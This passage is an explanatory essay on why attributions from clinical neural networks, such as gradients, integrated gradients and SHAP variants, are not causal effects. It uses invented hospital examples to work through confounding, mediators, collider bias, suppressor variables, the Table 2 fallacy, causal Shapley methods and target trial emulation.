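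A bootstrap interval shows the disagreement instead of removing it. Baxt and White brought the method to clinical networks in 1995, with their intervals for the inputs of Baxt's heart-attack network. For a modern risk network, a developer can proceed as follows:

1. Draw a new training set of the same size from the original patients, allowing repeats.
2. Train a network on it from a new random start.
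3. Compute the attribution for the patient in question.
4. Repeat a few hundred times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the values for each feature.

Step 2 needs a new random start for each resample. If creatinine and urea were exactly equal and every network began from (−0.3, 0.7), every resample would lead to weights that differ by 1 in urea's favour. The interval would be narrow, but its centre would be determined by the arbitrary starting weights.

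Retraining the network from new random starting weights might give both features intervals from −2 to 3. Because both intervals include zero, a reader could conclude that neither feature matters, even though their contributions add up to 1 every time. An interval for the combined contribution would show this, so grouping features and bootstrapping work best together.

An interval can also hide a split between patients, such as the two clusters of effects that Baxt (1994) traced to patients' other findings. If an input adds 0.1 to the output in half the patients and 0.5 in the other half, its average effect is 0.3, and a large study could put an interval around that average so narrow that it contains no patient's effect.

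## Why a contribution to a prediction is not a causal effect

Suppose a hospital retrains its risk network a hundred times, and every version gives one patient's vasopressor a contribution of +0.8. The hospital then knows how its networks respond to the drug input, but not whether the drug made the patient more likely to die, because changing a number in the input doesn't show how a different treatment would have affected the patient.

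Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate contributions to a prediction from causal effects by distinguishing a person's true features from the inputs entered into the algorithm. The features and inputs normally match, but anyone can overwrite an input without changing the person. The inputs cause the output, because the network calculates it only from them. Overwriting an input is therefore a true intervention, and predicting its result takes no medical knowledge. But Janzing and colleagues note that the output is "not a property of the external world".

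Some papers call attributions causal in this limited sense. Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, define the individual causal effect of setting input i to a value α as

effect = F(inputs with xᵢ set to α) − F(inputs as they were)

If α differs from the original value by a very small amount, dividing the effect by that amount gives the gradient. Sarpong and Commey write that all gradient-based methods compute associations rather than causal effects. This is correct for effects on patients but too broad for effects on the model's output, because a gradient measures an effect on the output.

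Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that the inputs do not cause one another, which is rarely true of measurements from the same patient. Setting the invented patient's vasopressor input to 0 lowers the predicted risk from 90% to 80%, with lactate held at 5 and heart rate at 70. Suppose instead that the staff stop the drug, the blood pressure falls, and the heart speeds up to 110 to compensate. The log-odds are then −4 + 4 + 0.02 × 110 + 0 = 2.2, and the predicted risk is 90% again. Neither figure is the patient's chance of dying without the drug, because the network learnt about risk without a vasopressor from patients whose doctors had decided against one, and most of them were probably less ill.

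An input can also be a consequence of the illness. If a machine filtered lactate out of the invented patient's blood until the level was 1.5, the network's predicted risk would fall from 90% to 31%, but the tissues would still be short of oxygen. Pieszko and colleagues made a similar change when they reset a woman's heart rate to 70 in their model's input.

### Seeing and doing

Causal inference has a notation for this difference. Let Y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so the average of Y, written E[Y], is the death rate.

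- E[Y | V = 1] is the death rate among patients who happened to receive a vasopressor.
- E[Y | do(V = 1)] is the death rate if everyone in the same population received one, whatever their doctors would have chosen.

Training on hospital records leads a network towards the death rate among patients with the same inputs, because its error is lowest on average when its output matches that rate. The death rate that would result from intervening to set those inputs is a different quantity, written with the "do" notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

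The table shows 1,000 invented patients. Doctors judge how severe each case is and then decide whether to give the drug, and severity is the only thing that affects both their decision and the patient's survival.

| Invented patients | Deaths with a vasopressor | Deaths without one |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 160 of 400 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Not severe | 5 of 100 (5%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |
| All | 165 of 500 (33%) | 90 of 500 (18%) |

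In both groups, patients on the drug die less often. Yet in the bottom row they die almost twice as often, because 80% of the patients on the drug are severe cases, compared with 20% of the others. Severity is a confounder, a common cause of the treatment and the outcome.

A well-trained network whose inputs include the drug but not severity predicts a 33% risk of death for patients on the drug and 18% for the rest. In log-odds, these are −0.71 and −1.52, so the drug's contribution is +0.81. The gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and SHAP all give this number if the log-odds are linear in the drug input and the reference is a patient without the drug. Training on these patients would therefore produce a weight close to the 0.8 in the invented risk network. The predictions are accurate, since a third of the patients on the drug do die.

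To find what the drug does, Janzing and colleagues use a standard adjustment formula. The observed death rate and the death rate under an intervention differ only in how they weight the severity groups, S:

E[Y | V = v] = Σₛ E[Y | V = v, S = s] × P(S = s | V = v)

E[Y | do(V = v)] = Σₛ E[Y | V = v, S = s] × P(S = s)

The observed rate uses the mix of severity among patients who got the drug, which gives 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 5% = 33%. The interventional rate uses the mix among all patients, because treatment would no longer depend on severity if everyone got the drug. This gives 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%.

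| | With the drug | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed, E[Y given V] | 33% | 18% | +15 points |
| Under intervention, E[Y given do(V)] | 22.5% | 30% | −7.5 points |

The drug therefore prevents 75 deaths per 1,000 patients on average, although the network's chart shows it as a reason for high risk. A clinician who stopped the drug because of that chart would cause deaths that the drug would have prevented. Huang and colleagues warn about vasopressors in PRIME-MoE for this reason.

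### Adding severity to the network

If developers add severity as an input, the sign of the drug's contribution reverses. Switching the drug input on now lowers the predicted log-odds by 0.41 in severe patients and by 0.75 in the others. If the network interpolates between the four patient groups in the simplest way, with one term for each input and one for their product, a severe patient on the drug gets contributions of +2.37 for severity and −0.58 for the drug. The baseline for both contributions is a patient who is neither severe nor on the drug.

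Hospitals do not record severity directly, so a real network would have only rough indicators of it. Suppose lactate is high in 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the others, regardless of their treatment and outcome. If the network uses lactate as an input instead of severity, the drug's contribution is +0.36 in patients with high lactate and +0.72 in the rest. Including lactate reduces the misleading contribution but does not reverse its sign.

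Even with severity as an input, the sign of the drug's contribution can depend on the version of SHAP. SHAP uses stand-in values for the features it has not yet switched to the patient's own. The marginal version takes them from all patients, while the conditional version takes them only from patients who match this patient on the features already switched. For a severe patient on the drug, the network's predicted risk is 40%, compared with an average of 25.5%.

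| Version of SHAP | Severity | Vasopressor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | +18.5 points | −4 points | +14.5 points |
| Conditional | +11.75 points | +2.75 points | +14.5 points |

The conditional version gives the drug a positive contribution because a patient on the drug is probably severely ill, so knowing only that the patient takes the drug raises the expected risk. Janzing and colleagues argue for the marginal version because it corresponds to overwriting inputs. They show that the conditional version can assign a nonzero contribution to an input that the network ignores, if that input always has the same value as one the network uses.

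Software and papers, including Sarpong and Commey, often call the marginal version "interventional". The name could easily mislead a clinician, because the intervention changes the network's inputs, not the patient's treatment. Here, the marginal version has the same sign as the drug's real effect only because severity is the sole confounder and is one of the network's inputs.

### The same network with the opposite effect

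A second invented hospital shows why no attribution method can solve this problem by itself. Its records of 1,000 patients have the same counts as the first hospital's, but this hospital assigned the drug at random and recorded severity the next day. By then, 80% of the patients on the drug had become severe, compared with 20% of the others, because the drug made many of the patients who took it worse.

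Severity is now a mediator, a step on the path from the drug to death. Because the drug was assigned at random, the observed death rates of 33% with the drug and 18% without it are also the rates we would expect if everyone or no one were given the drug. The drug therefore raises mortality by 15 percentage points. Comparing patients of equal severity would hide this harm, because the drug kills mainly by making patients' illness severe.

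| | Hospital where severity guides treatment | Hospital where treatment changes severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drug's contribution without severity as an input | +0.81 | +0.81 |
| Drug's contribution with severity as an input | −0.41 or −0.75 | −0.41 or −0.75 |
| Drug's effect on mortality | −7.5 points | +15 points |

Training depends only on the records, so the same procedure would produce the same network in both hospitals, with the same gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP values. No calculation on the network could give the right effect for both hospitals, however accurately it described the network. The missing information is whether severity came before or after treatment, and how the staff chose whom to treat.

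Adding inputs to a network usually makes its predictions more accurate, but it does not reliably bring an input's contribution closer to its causal effect. In this comparison, adding severity moves the drug's contribution towards its causal effect in one hospital and away from it in the other.

### A simulated kidney clinic

Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, tested what an attribution method shows when the causes are known. They simulated patients in whom smoking, high blood pressure, age and diabetes affect kidney disease in specified ways. They then trained a model on 20,000 simulated hospital patients to predict the disease from smoking, high blood pressure, age and insulin prescriptions. On 100,000 new patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.80 and its predicted risks matched the observed rates well. Yet its SHAP values were misleading about three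 of the four inputs.

Insulin had the strongest association with predicted risk, although it had no effect on kidney disease in the simulation. Diabetes caused both kidney disease and the insulin prescriptions, but the model did not have diabetes as an input, so insulin served as a marker for it. Carriero and colleagues point out that stopping insulin would not prevent kidney disease and would probably make patients' health worse.

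Smoking had the weakest association, although it was a true cause. It acted through a mediator, high blood pressure, which the model already had as an input. Suppose 50% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have high blood pressure, and kidney disease affects 30% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of people without it. Smokers then have a 20% risk of kidney disease and non-smokers 14%. A network with only smoking as an input would attribute those 6 points to smoking, while a perfectly accurate network with both inputs would attribute nothing to it. Giving up smoking could still reduce the risk of kidney disease by lowering blood pressure.

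Older people in the simulation were more likely to have kidney disease, but the SHAP values showed older age lowering the predicted risk. The sign was reversed because all the patients were in hospital, and both age and kidney disease make admission more likely. Admission is a collider, a common effect of two variables. Selecting people by a collider can create an association between its causes or reverse an existing one.

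For example, a hypothetical town has 1,000 younger and 1,000 older people. Its hospital admits half of the people with kidney disease, whatever their age. It also admits 2% of younger and 20% of older people without the disease, for other reasons.

| Invented town | Kidney disease in the town | Admitted with kidney disease | Admitted without it | Kidney disease among patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
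| Younger | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 25 | 19 | 57% |
| Older | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 | 180 | 22% |

Older people have twice the risk of younger people in the town but less than half their risk in the hospital, where many older patients are there for other reasons. A network trained on the hospital's patients would correctly predict a higher risk for younger patients. A developer who reversed the sign of age's contribution to match medical knowledge would make the predictions for those patients worse. Carriero and colleagues therefore caution against judging a model by whether its explanations look medically sensible.

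This kind of selection is common in real data. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, warn about it in studies of hospital patients, people who had been tested, and volunteers. *Application of information from external data to correct for collider bias* notes that only about 15% of cases, the most severe, needed hospital care, and cites suggestions that selection explains why smokers appeared less likely to catch the virus. Researchers train many clinical networks on intensive-care databases, whose patients are even more strictly selected.

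Carriero and colleagues used SHAP on boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees and have no useful gradient. But the misleading pattern came from the simulated patients rather than from the trees or SHAP. Simulated patients on insulin had more kidney disease, so any accurate model without diabetes as an input has to predict a higher risk for them. A neural network trained on the same records would do so too, and integrated gradients comparing a patient not on insulin with an otherwise identical patient on it would attribute the whole difference in predicted risk to insulin. Carriero and colleagues make the same point about models simple enough to read directly.

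The simulation shows that a model can predict well, and attributions can describe it correctly, while those for three out of four inputs are misleading about what to do. It can't show how often this happens in real clinical networks, because the researchers built all three problems into it. They could explain each surprising result because they had only a handful of variables and a known causal diagram, but a hospital with a hundred variables and no diagram usually could not.

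### Inputs that cancel noise

Insulin was associated with kidney disease, but a network can also give a large weight to an input that has no association with the outcome. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable because it improves predictions by cancelling irrelevant variation in another input.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a network has to adjust for a patient's age to detect an unusually high reading.

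To put invented numbers on this, suppose that healthy people have a systolic pressure of 100 plus half their age, that the disease adds 20, and that it is equally common at every age. A network could then use

F = 0.3 × pressure − 0.15 × age − 33

This gives −3 (a risk of 5%) for every healthy person and +3 (95%) for everyone with the disease. When a healthy 80-year-old with a pressure of 140 is compared with a healthy 40-year-old with a pressure of 120, integrated gradients gives blood pressure +6 and age −6. The chart shows two long bars that cancel exactly, and age appears strongly protective, although it has nothing to do with the disease.

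The gradient has the same problem. It is −0.15 per year of age for every patient, but the network's output does not vary with age among people in this invented population. If a healthy person aged from 40 to 80, their blood pressure would rise too, and the output would stay at −3. The gradient measures how the output would change if a person got older while their blood pressure stayed the same, which here would mean losing or gaining part of the disease.

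Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, work out the general case for two inputs. One input is the outcome plus noise. The other is only noise, with a correlation of c to the noise in the first. If the two noises have standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best possible linear classifier has weights in the ratio

suppressor's weight / informative input's weight = −c × s₁/s₂

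The suppressor's weight is zero only if the noises are uncorrelated or the informative input has no noise. With c = 0.8 and s₁ three times s₂, its weight is 2.4 times that of the informative input in magnitude. Ranking the inputs by gradient magnitude would then put the suppressor first, even though it is unrelated to the outcome.

Wilming and colleagues also show that changing the reference does not stop integrated gradients from assigning importance to a suppressor. Their printed formula contains squared values, but for a weighted sum the contribution is the weight times the difference from the reference. Their conclusion holds with either formula, because the suppressor gets a nonzero contribution whenever the patient's value differs from the reference value. They find that SHAP and LIME assign importance to suppressors too. In an earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth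 data with suppressor variables* (2021), many popular methods performed poorly on simulated data of this kind.

The usual checks on an attribution would not reveal a suppressor. If a tester changed the healthy 80-year-old's age to 40, the network's predicted risk would jump from 5% to 95%. A perturbation test would therefore show that age is important, which is true in the sense that the network cannot work properly without it. Haufe and colleagues object that such tests measure only the network's response, while most readers take "important" to mean that a feature is related to the outcome.

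One proposed minimum requirement is that a method should mark a feature as important only if it has a statistical association with the outcome. This would be unreasonable for someone who only wants to know how the network responds to its inputs, because for that purpose hiding age would be an error. The requirement makes more sense for a researcher looking for signs of disease.

Some methods meet Haufe and colleagues' requirement in the cases that Wilming and colleagues studied. One of them, Pattern, replaces each weight with the covariance between the input and the network's output, which measures how far they rise and fall together across patients. This covariance is zero for age in the invented example. But insulin would still get credit in the simulated kidney clinic, because it rises and falls with the predicted risk. Haufe and colleagues accordingly describe their requirement as necessary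 but not sufficient.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical researchers met this problem long before they used neural networks. In many medical papers, Table 1 describes the patients and Table 2 lists regression coefficients, one for each variable. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of reading all those coefficients as the same kind of effect.

Their example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke over the next ten years. Age and smoking may affect both HIV and stroke, so the researchers include them in a logistic regression:

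log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

The three coefficients in the table measure different kinds of effect. If there are no other confounders, β₁ is the total effect of HIV on the log-odds of stroke. β₂ is only a direct effect of smoking, because the regression compares people with the same HIV status and so leaves out any harm that smoking does by making HIV infection more likely. β₃ is also only a direct effect, because it leaves out any effect that age has through smoking and HIV.

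The differences get worse if an unmeasured factor, such as poverty, affects both smoking and stroke, because the same regression then gives a valid effect for HIV but not for smoking or age. The HIV estimate is still correct because holding smoking and age constant blocks every path from poverty to HIV. The smoking coefficient is confounded by poverty. The age coefficient is also biased, even though age and poverty are unrelated in the population, because both affect smoking, and comparing people who smoke equally creates an association between them.

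An attribution chart for a risk network has the same structure. In a logistic regression, the gradient of the log-odds with respect to an input is its coefficient, so a chart of gradients is Table 2 in graphical form. In a neural network, the gradient is a coefficient that varies from patient to patient, and integrated gradients uses an average of such coefficients. Averaging them does not change which variables the network holds constant. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that a single model applies the same adjustments to every variable, although a confounder for one effect may be a mediator or collider for another.

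In a well-known case from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, *OpenSAFELY* linked the records of 17,278,392 adults in England to 10,926 deaths from the disease. *Lost without a cause*, a paper on causal diagrams, describes how the researchers put age, health behaviours and existing illnesses into one regression, in which current smokers appeared to have a lower risk than people who had never smoked. The researchers warned against interpreting the results causally, but readers did so anyway, and sometimes the researchers did too. According to *Lost without a cause*, policies based on these interpretations may have put vulnerable people at greater risk. Westreich, Edwards and Van Smeden (2021), in *Comment on Williamson et al. (OpenSAFELY)*, identified the problem as the Table 2 fallacy.

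Some of the illnesses in the regression, such as chronic lung disease, can result from smoking, so holding them constant removes part of smoking's harm from the estimate. That alone would normally shrink the apparent effect towards zero rather than reverse it. Collider bias could explain the reversal, because among people with lung disease, those who never smoked must have it for some other reason, which may itself be dangerous. With more than 17 million people in the data, the odd result for smoking was unlikely to be due to chance.

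Epidemiologists disagree about which estimates to report. Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the main exposure, or else labelling each estimate as a total or direct effect and fitting separate models where necessary. In their simpler example, which has no unmeasured factor, estimating the total effect of smoking requires a model without HIV, and estimating the total effect of age requires a model with age alone. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, is stricter and says that the other coefficients are not worth reporting. *Reflection on modern methods* notes that estimating the effect of a different exposure generally requires a different model. Kim and colleagues' network has 107 inputs, so replacing its chart with effect estimates could require more than a hundred separate analyses.

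### Stable, but still not causal

Retraining, smoothing and averaging reduce the variation that comes from random starts, noisy measurements and small samples. They do not reduce confounding, because it is in the records used to train every version of the network. Suppressors also persist through these steps. Haufe and colleagues note that a method may consistently highlight a suppressor, and that this consistency may convince people that the suppressor carries information about the outcome.

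In the vasopressor example, the 95% confidence interval for the drug's contribution of +0.81 runs from 0.51 to 1.10 with 1,000 patients. With 100,000 patients in the same proportions, it would run from 0.78 to 0.84, and networks trained on different samples would agree almost perfectly. But in the hospital where severity guides treatment, the drug's actual effect on the same scale is −0.39, so the larger study would only make a wrong estimate of the effect look more certain. In the hospital that assigned the drug at random, the same narrow interval would contain the actual effect.

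## What it takes to give an attribution a causal meaning

An attribution needs information from outside the network to give the drug's correct effect in both invented hospitals. Sarpong and Commey call combining attribution with causal modelling the clearest open problem in the field. Proposals range from methods that need no medical knowledge to ones that need a full causal diagram.

### Effects on the network's output

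The approach of Janzing and colleagues, which matches the marginal version of SHAP, requires the fewest assumptions. They fix some inputs at the patient's values, draw the remaining inputs from the records of all patients, and average the network's output. The drawn inputs keep their usual correlations with one another, but not with the fixed inputs. This is the right intervention on a network, but the result describes only the inputs' causal effect on the network's output, not on the patient.

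Integrated gradients has the same kind of causal reading. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes it as the average effect that very small increases in an input have on the output along the path, multiplied by the difference between the patient's value for that input and the reference value.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also define an average causal effect, which does not depend on one patient's other inputs:

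effect of setting xᵢ to α = E[output | do(xᵢ = α)] − the average of E[output | do(xᵢ)] over the input's whole range

In the invented risk network, a lactate of 5 has an effect of +0.8 on the log-odds if recorded lactates range from 0 to 10, and +0.4 if they range from 0 to 20. The range therefore serves as a reference. The effects of the inputs need not add up to the prediction.

A causal attribution measures how an input affects the network's output, which can differ from how it affects the true class. In one test, researchers trained a network on sequences in which only the first three numbers determined the class, and it reached 99% accuracy. A causal attribution method gave the third number an effect of zero, while integrated gradients gave it a clearly positive score. Replacing the third number with noise changed none of a million predictions, so zero was correct for this network, even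 though the third number helped determine the true class.

Their assumption that inputs do not cause one another still allows inputs to share a hidden cause. *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) drops the assumption. It defines the direct effect of an input as the change in the output when that input changes but the inputs it influences keep the values they would have had without the change. The indirect effect is the change in the output when only those influenced inputs change, and the total effect is the sum of the two.

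### Dividing credit along a chain

In the earlier example of smoking, high blood pressure and kidney disease, an accurate network ignores smoking and predicts a 30% risk for people with high blood pressure and 10% for everyone else. Its average prediction would be 20% if everyone smoked and 14% if nobody did, so smoking has no direct effect on the output but an indirect effect of 6 percentage points through blood pressure.

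In a population where half the people smoke, a smoker with high blood pressure has a predicted risk of 30%, 13 points above the average of 17%. The marginal version of SHAP gives all 13 points to blood pressure and none to smoking.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) object that this ignores root causes. They still switch the features to the patient's values one at a time, in every order, but each switch also shifts the features downstream of it. If smoking is switched first, the average prediction rises from 17% to 20%, and switching blood pressure then raises it to 30%. If blood pressure is switched first, it accounts for all 13 points and smoking adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives smoking 1.5 points, all of it indirect, and blood pressure 11.5.

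*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) keeps only the orders in which causes precede their effects. Smoking then gets 3 points and blood pressure gets 10. The 3 points are half of smoking's 6-point effect because half of the comparison population already smokes. Someone more interested in immediate causes can reverse the order, which gives blood pressure all 13 points.

This method needs only a partial ordering of the features. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income from census data and specified that age, sex, race and native country come before the other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours.

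*Shapley Flow* (Wang, Wiens and Lundberg, 2021) avoids splitting the credit by assigning it to the arrows of the diagram instead of the features. If the causes of high blood pressure add up, the arrow from smoking to blood pressure carries 3 points, an arrow from blood pressure's other causes carries 10, and the arrow from blood pressure to the prediction carries all 13. The diagram shows both direct and indirect influence, but it would be hard to read with a hundred features.

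The researchers tried Shapley Flow on a model of survival in 9,932 participants in an American health survey. When they compared one 40-year-old with a 35-year-old, age raised the predicted risk of death under Shapley Flow but lowered it under the conditional version of SHAP. The 40-year-old had low magnesium, which is more typical of someone older. Given that magnesium level, adding the person's age to the calculation lowered the expected risk. The researchers describe their causal diagram as an oversimplification, meant only for illustration.

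The causal diagram matters because the same patient records may fit several diagrams. Suppose stress leads to both smoking and high blood pressure, and smoking does not affect blood pressure. The records could be the same as if smoking did affect it, but the contribution assigned to smoking would depend on the attribution method.

| Smoking's contribution (points) | Smoking raises blood pressure | Stress raises both |
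|---|---|---|
| Marginal Shapley | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional Shapley | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley | +3 | +1.5 |
| Causal Shapley | +1.5 | 0 |

Only causal Shapley values credit smoking when it affects blood pressure and give it no credit when it doesn't. Asymmetric Shapley values still credit smoking in the last column because they use ordinary correlations once the feature order is set.

Heskes and colleagues also found that asymmetric values can jump when someone adds an arrow of zero strength to the causal diagram. If a network outputs 1 when a patient has exactly one of two equally common findings, each finding gets ¼ of a point for that patient. Adding an arrow from one finding to the other changes these values to 0 and ½, even if the first finding has no influence on the second. They also acknowledge that their own approach cannot compute every causal effect, even with a complete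 diagram and full knowledge of how the features are distributed.

### A gradient version

All the methods that use a diagram so far are Shapley methods, which become slow with many features. *Causal Integrated Gradients*, which appeared in October 2026, offers a gradient version. It fits a small auxiliary model that predicts each feature from its causes, then splits the feature's change along the path into a predicted part, which is credited to the causes, and a remainder. In the kidney example, with the population average as the reference, smoking gets 3 points and blood pressure 10, the same as with asymmetric Shapley values. Ordinary integrated gradients gives 0 and 13.

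The method takes more computation than ordinary integrated gradients but can handle thousands of features. On simulated data with known mechanisms, it ranked the features at the top of the causal diagram almost exactly by their true effects on the output of a fitted model. This test can't show whether the method would find effects on patients.

The researchers then deliberately introduced errors into the diagram. In a simulation of gene activity, they scored how well the method found the genes that drive a cell's development, where 0 is a random ranking and 100 is the best possible. With the correct diagram, the method scored 98.

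| Share of arrows altered among the driving genes | Arrows removed | Arrows reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 93 | 79 | 96 |
| 50% | 90 | 62 | 95 |
| 75% | 70 | 51 | 94 |

False arrows do little harm because the auxiliary model finds no relationship for them to represent, so an analyst who is unsure whether an arrow exists should probably include it. Reversed arrows do the most damage, and in medicine people often disagree about the direction. Obesity and sleep apnoea, for example, may each make the other worse, but this method does not allow loops.

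If the diagram omits a common cause of two features, the auxiliary model can't account for it, and the method adds that cause's influence to a feature's direct effect. A better auxiliary model would not fix this. The method can also credit a feature that the network never uses, as long as that feature influences one the network does use. Its developers point out that this makes the method unsuitable for finding faults in a network. They present its results as candidates for experiments, not as clinical conclusions.

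### Learning the diagram from the records

Hospitals rarely have a diagram for all their variables. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to learn one from the data. Their method has four steps:

1. Start with a line between every pair of variables, and delete the line if the two are statistically independent once certain other variables are known.
2. Work out the direction of as many lines as the pattern of independence allows.
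3. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression.
4. Compute Shapley values that respect the diagram, multiply each by the feature's relative causal strength, and rescale them to add up to the prediction.

The second step often leaves some causal directions undetermined. In the kidney example, smoking and kidney disease are independent once blood pressure is known. The same would hold if kidney disease raised blood pressure and high blood pressure led people to smoke, so no independence test could rule out this implausible diagram. Even with the right diagram, the fourth step gives smoking only 0.5 points and blood pressure 12.5, because it reduces smoking's share again for having the weaker effect.

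In a simulation where smoking and stress caused both lung cancer risk and coffee drinking, ordinary SHAP gave coffee a substantial contribution, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. The algorithm had recovered the correct causal diagram from 800 simulated people, but the relationships were linear and there were no hidden variables.

The results on real patients are much weaker. Ng and colleagues added features to a random forest in order of importance and measured how quickly its predictions improved. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP and the conditional version of SHAP both had an average AUROC of 0.859. For colorectal cancer, Causal SHAP had 0.627 and an ordinary version of SHAP had 0.626. These differences are far smaller than the variation between runs of about 0.02. The test also measures usefulness for prediction, so even a much higher score would not have shown that the attributions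 were causal. Causal SHAP assumes that no hidden variable influences the data, which is hard to defend for hospital records.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the network

Another Shapley method, do-Shapley, attributes the patient's actual outcome, rather than the network's output, to the features. Its contributions describe how the outcome would change under interventions on the features. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) shows how to estimate these contributions when the causal diagram is known. The paper argues that the marginal and conditional versions misrepresent the process that produced the data because they ignore its causal structure.

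Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, also explain the outcome, but ask whether a feature is informative about it. Their example is a glucose test for diabetes in patients who were supposed to fast but ate breakfast. Glucose averages 85, plus 0.4 for each unit of carbohydrate eaten and 40 if the patient has diabetes. With their figures, a reading of 115 means a 91% chance of diabetes if the patient ate nothing, but less than 0.1% after an average breakfast. Breakfast is a suppressor, so ordinary Shapley values make a large breakfast look protective.

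Their solution is to intervene on the other features and only observe the one in question:

importance of xⱼ = E[Y | xⱼ, do(other features)] − E[Y | do(other features)]

They average this over different sets of other features, as Shapley's rule does. Setting a patient's glucose to 115 by intervention would remove its link with both breakfast and diabetes, so breakfast gets zero, but glucose keeps its positive importance. Causal Shapley values still make breakfast look protective, because entering a larger breakfast lowers the network's output. Do-Shapley gives zero to both features because neither causes diabetes.

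cc-Shapley never intervenes on the feature it is measuring, so the importance it assigns to glucose is not a treatment effect. In the simulated kidney clinic, it would still assign importance to insulin. The method also needs a known causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and its values need not add up to the prediction. It requires fitting two models for each pairing of a feature with a set of other features. Martin and Haufe's one real dataset has eight proteins, and a network with 107 inputs would require far too much computation without an approximation. No gradient version has appeared.

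### When the output stands in for the patient

A causal diagram solves the problem of the two hospitals if severity is one of the network's inputs. An intervention on the drug leaves the severity input unchanged where severity guides treatment, but changes it where treatment affects severity. The effect on the network's average output then matches the drug's real effect on mortality in both hospitals.

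| Percentage points | Severity guides treatment | Treatment changes severity |
|---|---|---|
| Drug's effect on mortality | −7.5 | +15 |
| Its effect on the network's output, using the diagram | −7.5 | +15 |
| Causal Shapley value for a severe patient on the drug | −2.5 | +1.25 |
| Marginal Shapley value for the same patient | −4 | −4 |

The causal Shapley values have the right signs but are much too small, because they are measured against a population in which half the people already take the drug, and because part of the drug's influence is assigned to severity. Someone who wants the size of an effect should therefore compute it directly rather than read it from the attributions.

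The output matches the outcome here for three reasons. The network predicts accurately for every combination of drug and severity, including uncommon ones such as severe patients without the drug. No hidden variable affects both treatment and survival, and neither input is a consequence of the outcome in the way that high glucose is a consequence of diabetes.

If any of these conditions fails, a correct diagram of the inputs is not enough to give an attribution a causal meaning. For example, if the first hospital's network has the drug as its only input, the diagram can't contain a wrong arrow between inputs, but switching the drug on still raises the predicted risk. Causal Shapley values, asymmetric Shapley values, Shapley Flow, Causal SHAP and causal integrated gradients all explain the model's output, so they depend on these conditions when someone applies them to a patient.

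### Estimating the effect of a treatment

A randomised trial is the most direct way to measure a treatment's effect. The drug is assigned at random, so the two groups should be similar in severity and every other prior characteristic, measured or not, apart from random variation. The difference in death rates then estimates the drug's average effect on mortality in those patients. Doctors can't ethically withhold vasopressors from patients in severe shock, so a trial might compare starting them earlier with starting them later.

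When a trial isn't possible, researchers can design a study of existing records to imitate one, which they call emulating a target trial:

1. Define which patients would have been eligible.
2. Define the treatments to compare, such as starting a vasopressor now or not starting one now.
3. Begin follow-up at the moment of that decision in both groups.
4. Adjust for everything recorded before that moment that influenced both the decision and survival.
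5. Compare deaths over a fixed period.

The third step prevents the common mistake of counting everyone who never got the drug as untreated. That would put all the patients who died before they could start the drug in the untreated group, making the drug look better than it is.

One way to do the fourth step is to weight each patient by 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. In the first invented hospital, 80% of severe patients got the drug, so each of them counts as 1.25 patients, and each severe patient without it counts as 5. Only 20% of the other patients got the drug, so each of them counts as 5, and each of those without it counts as 1.25. Weighted deaths are 160 × 1.25 + 5 × 5 = 225 per 1,000 with the drug and 50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25 = 300 per 1,000 without it, which match the correct rates of 22.5% and 30%. The calculation works only because severity was recorded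 and was the only confounder.

*ConfoundingSHAP* (2026) uses Shapley values in this kind of study to divide the measured confounding among the recorded variables. This could show researchers which variables most need careful measurement. The paper notes that the results depend on which variables are available, so they can't reveal an unrecorded confounder.

A clinician also needs to know what a treatment would do for a particular kind of patient. Models for prediction under intervention estimate a risk for each treatment option. At the first hospital, such a model would estimate a severe patient's risk at 40% with the drug and 50% without it. The model can be a neural network, but its developers have to handle confounding as in an emulated trial and leave out inputs measured after the treatment decision. At the second hospital, a network that used the next day's severity would give the same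 two estimates, but the apparent benefit would be false. AUROC can't detect this error, because each patient's outcome is known only under the treatment they received.

These designs usually estimate the effects of one or a few treatments, not of every input on a chart. A trial that randomises vasopressors does not randomise age, lactate or heart rate. An emulated trial adjusts for the confounders of one treatment, so interpreting the other variables' estimates as causal effects would repeat the Table 2 fallacy. Some inputs also have no single effect to estimate. For example, fluids, surgery on an infected wound and a machine that filters the blood could all lower a patient's lactate, but each could change the chance of survival by a different amount.

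## How clinicians and researchers use, read and report attributions

Few inputs on a risk chart will ever have their treatment effects estimated, but people can still use the chart for other purposes. The purpose determines what the attribution must show accurately and which of its weaknesses matters most.

| Use | What the attribution must describe correctly | Most important weakness |
|---|---|---|
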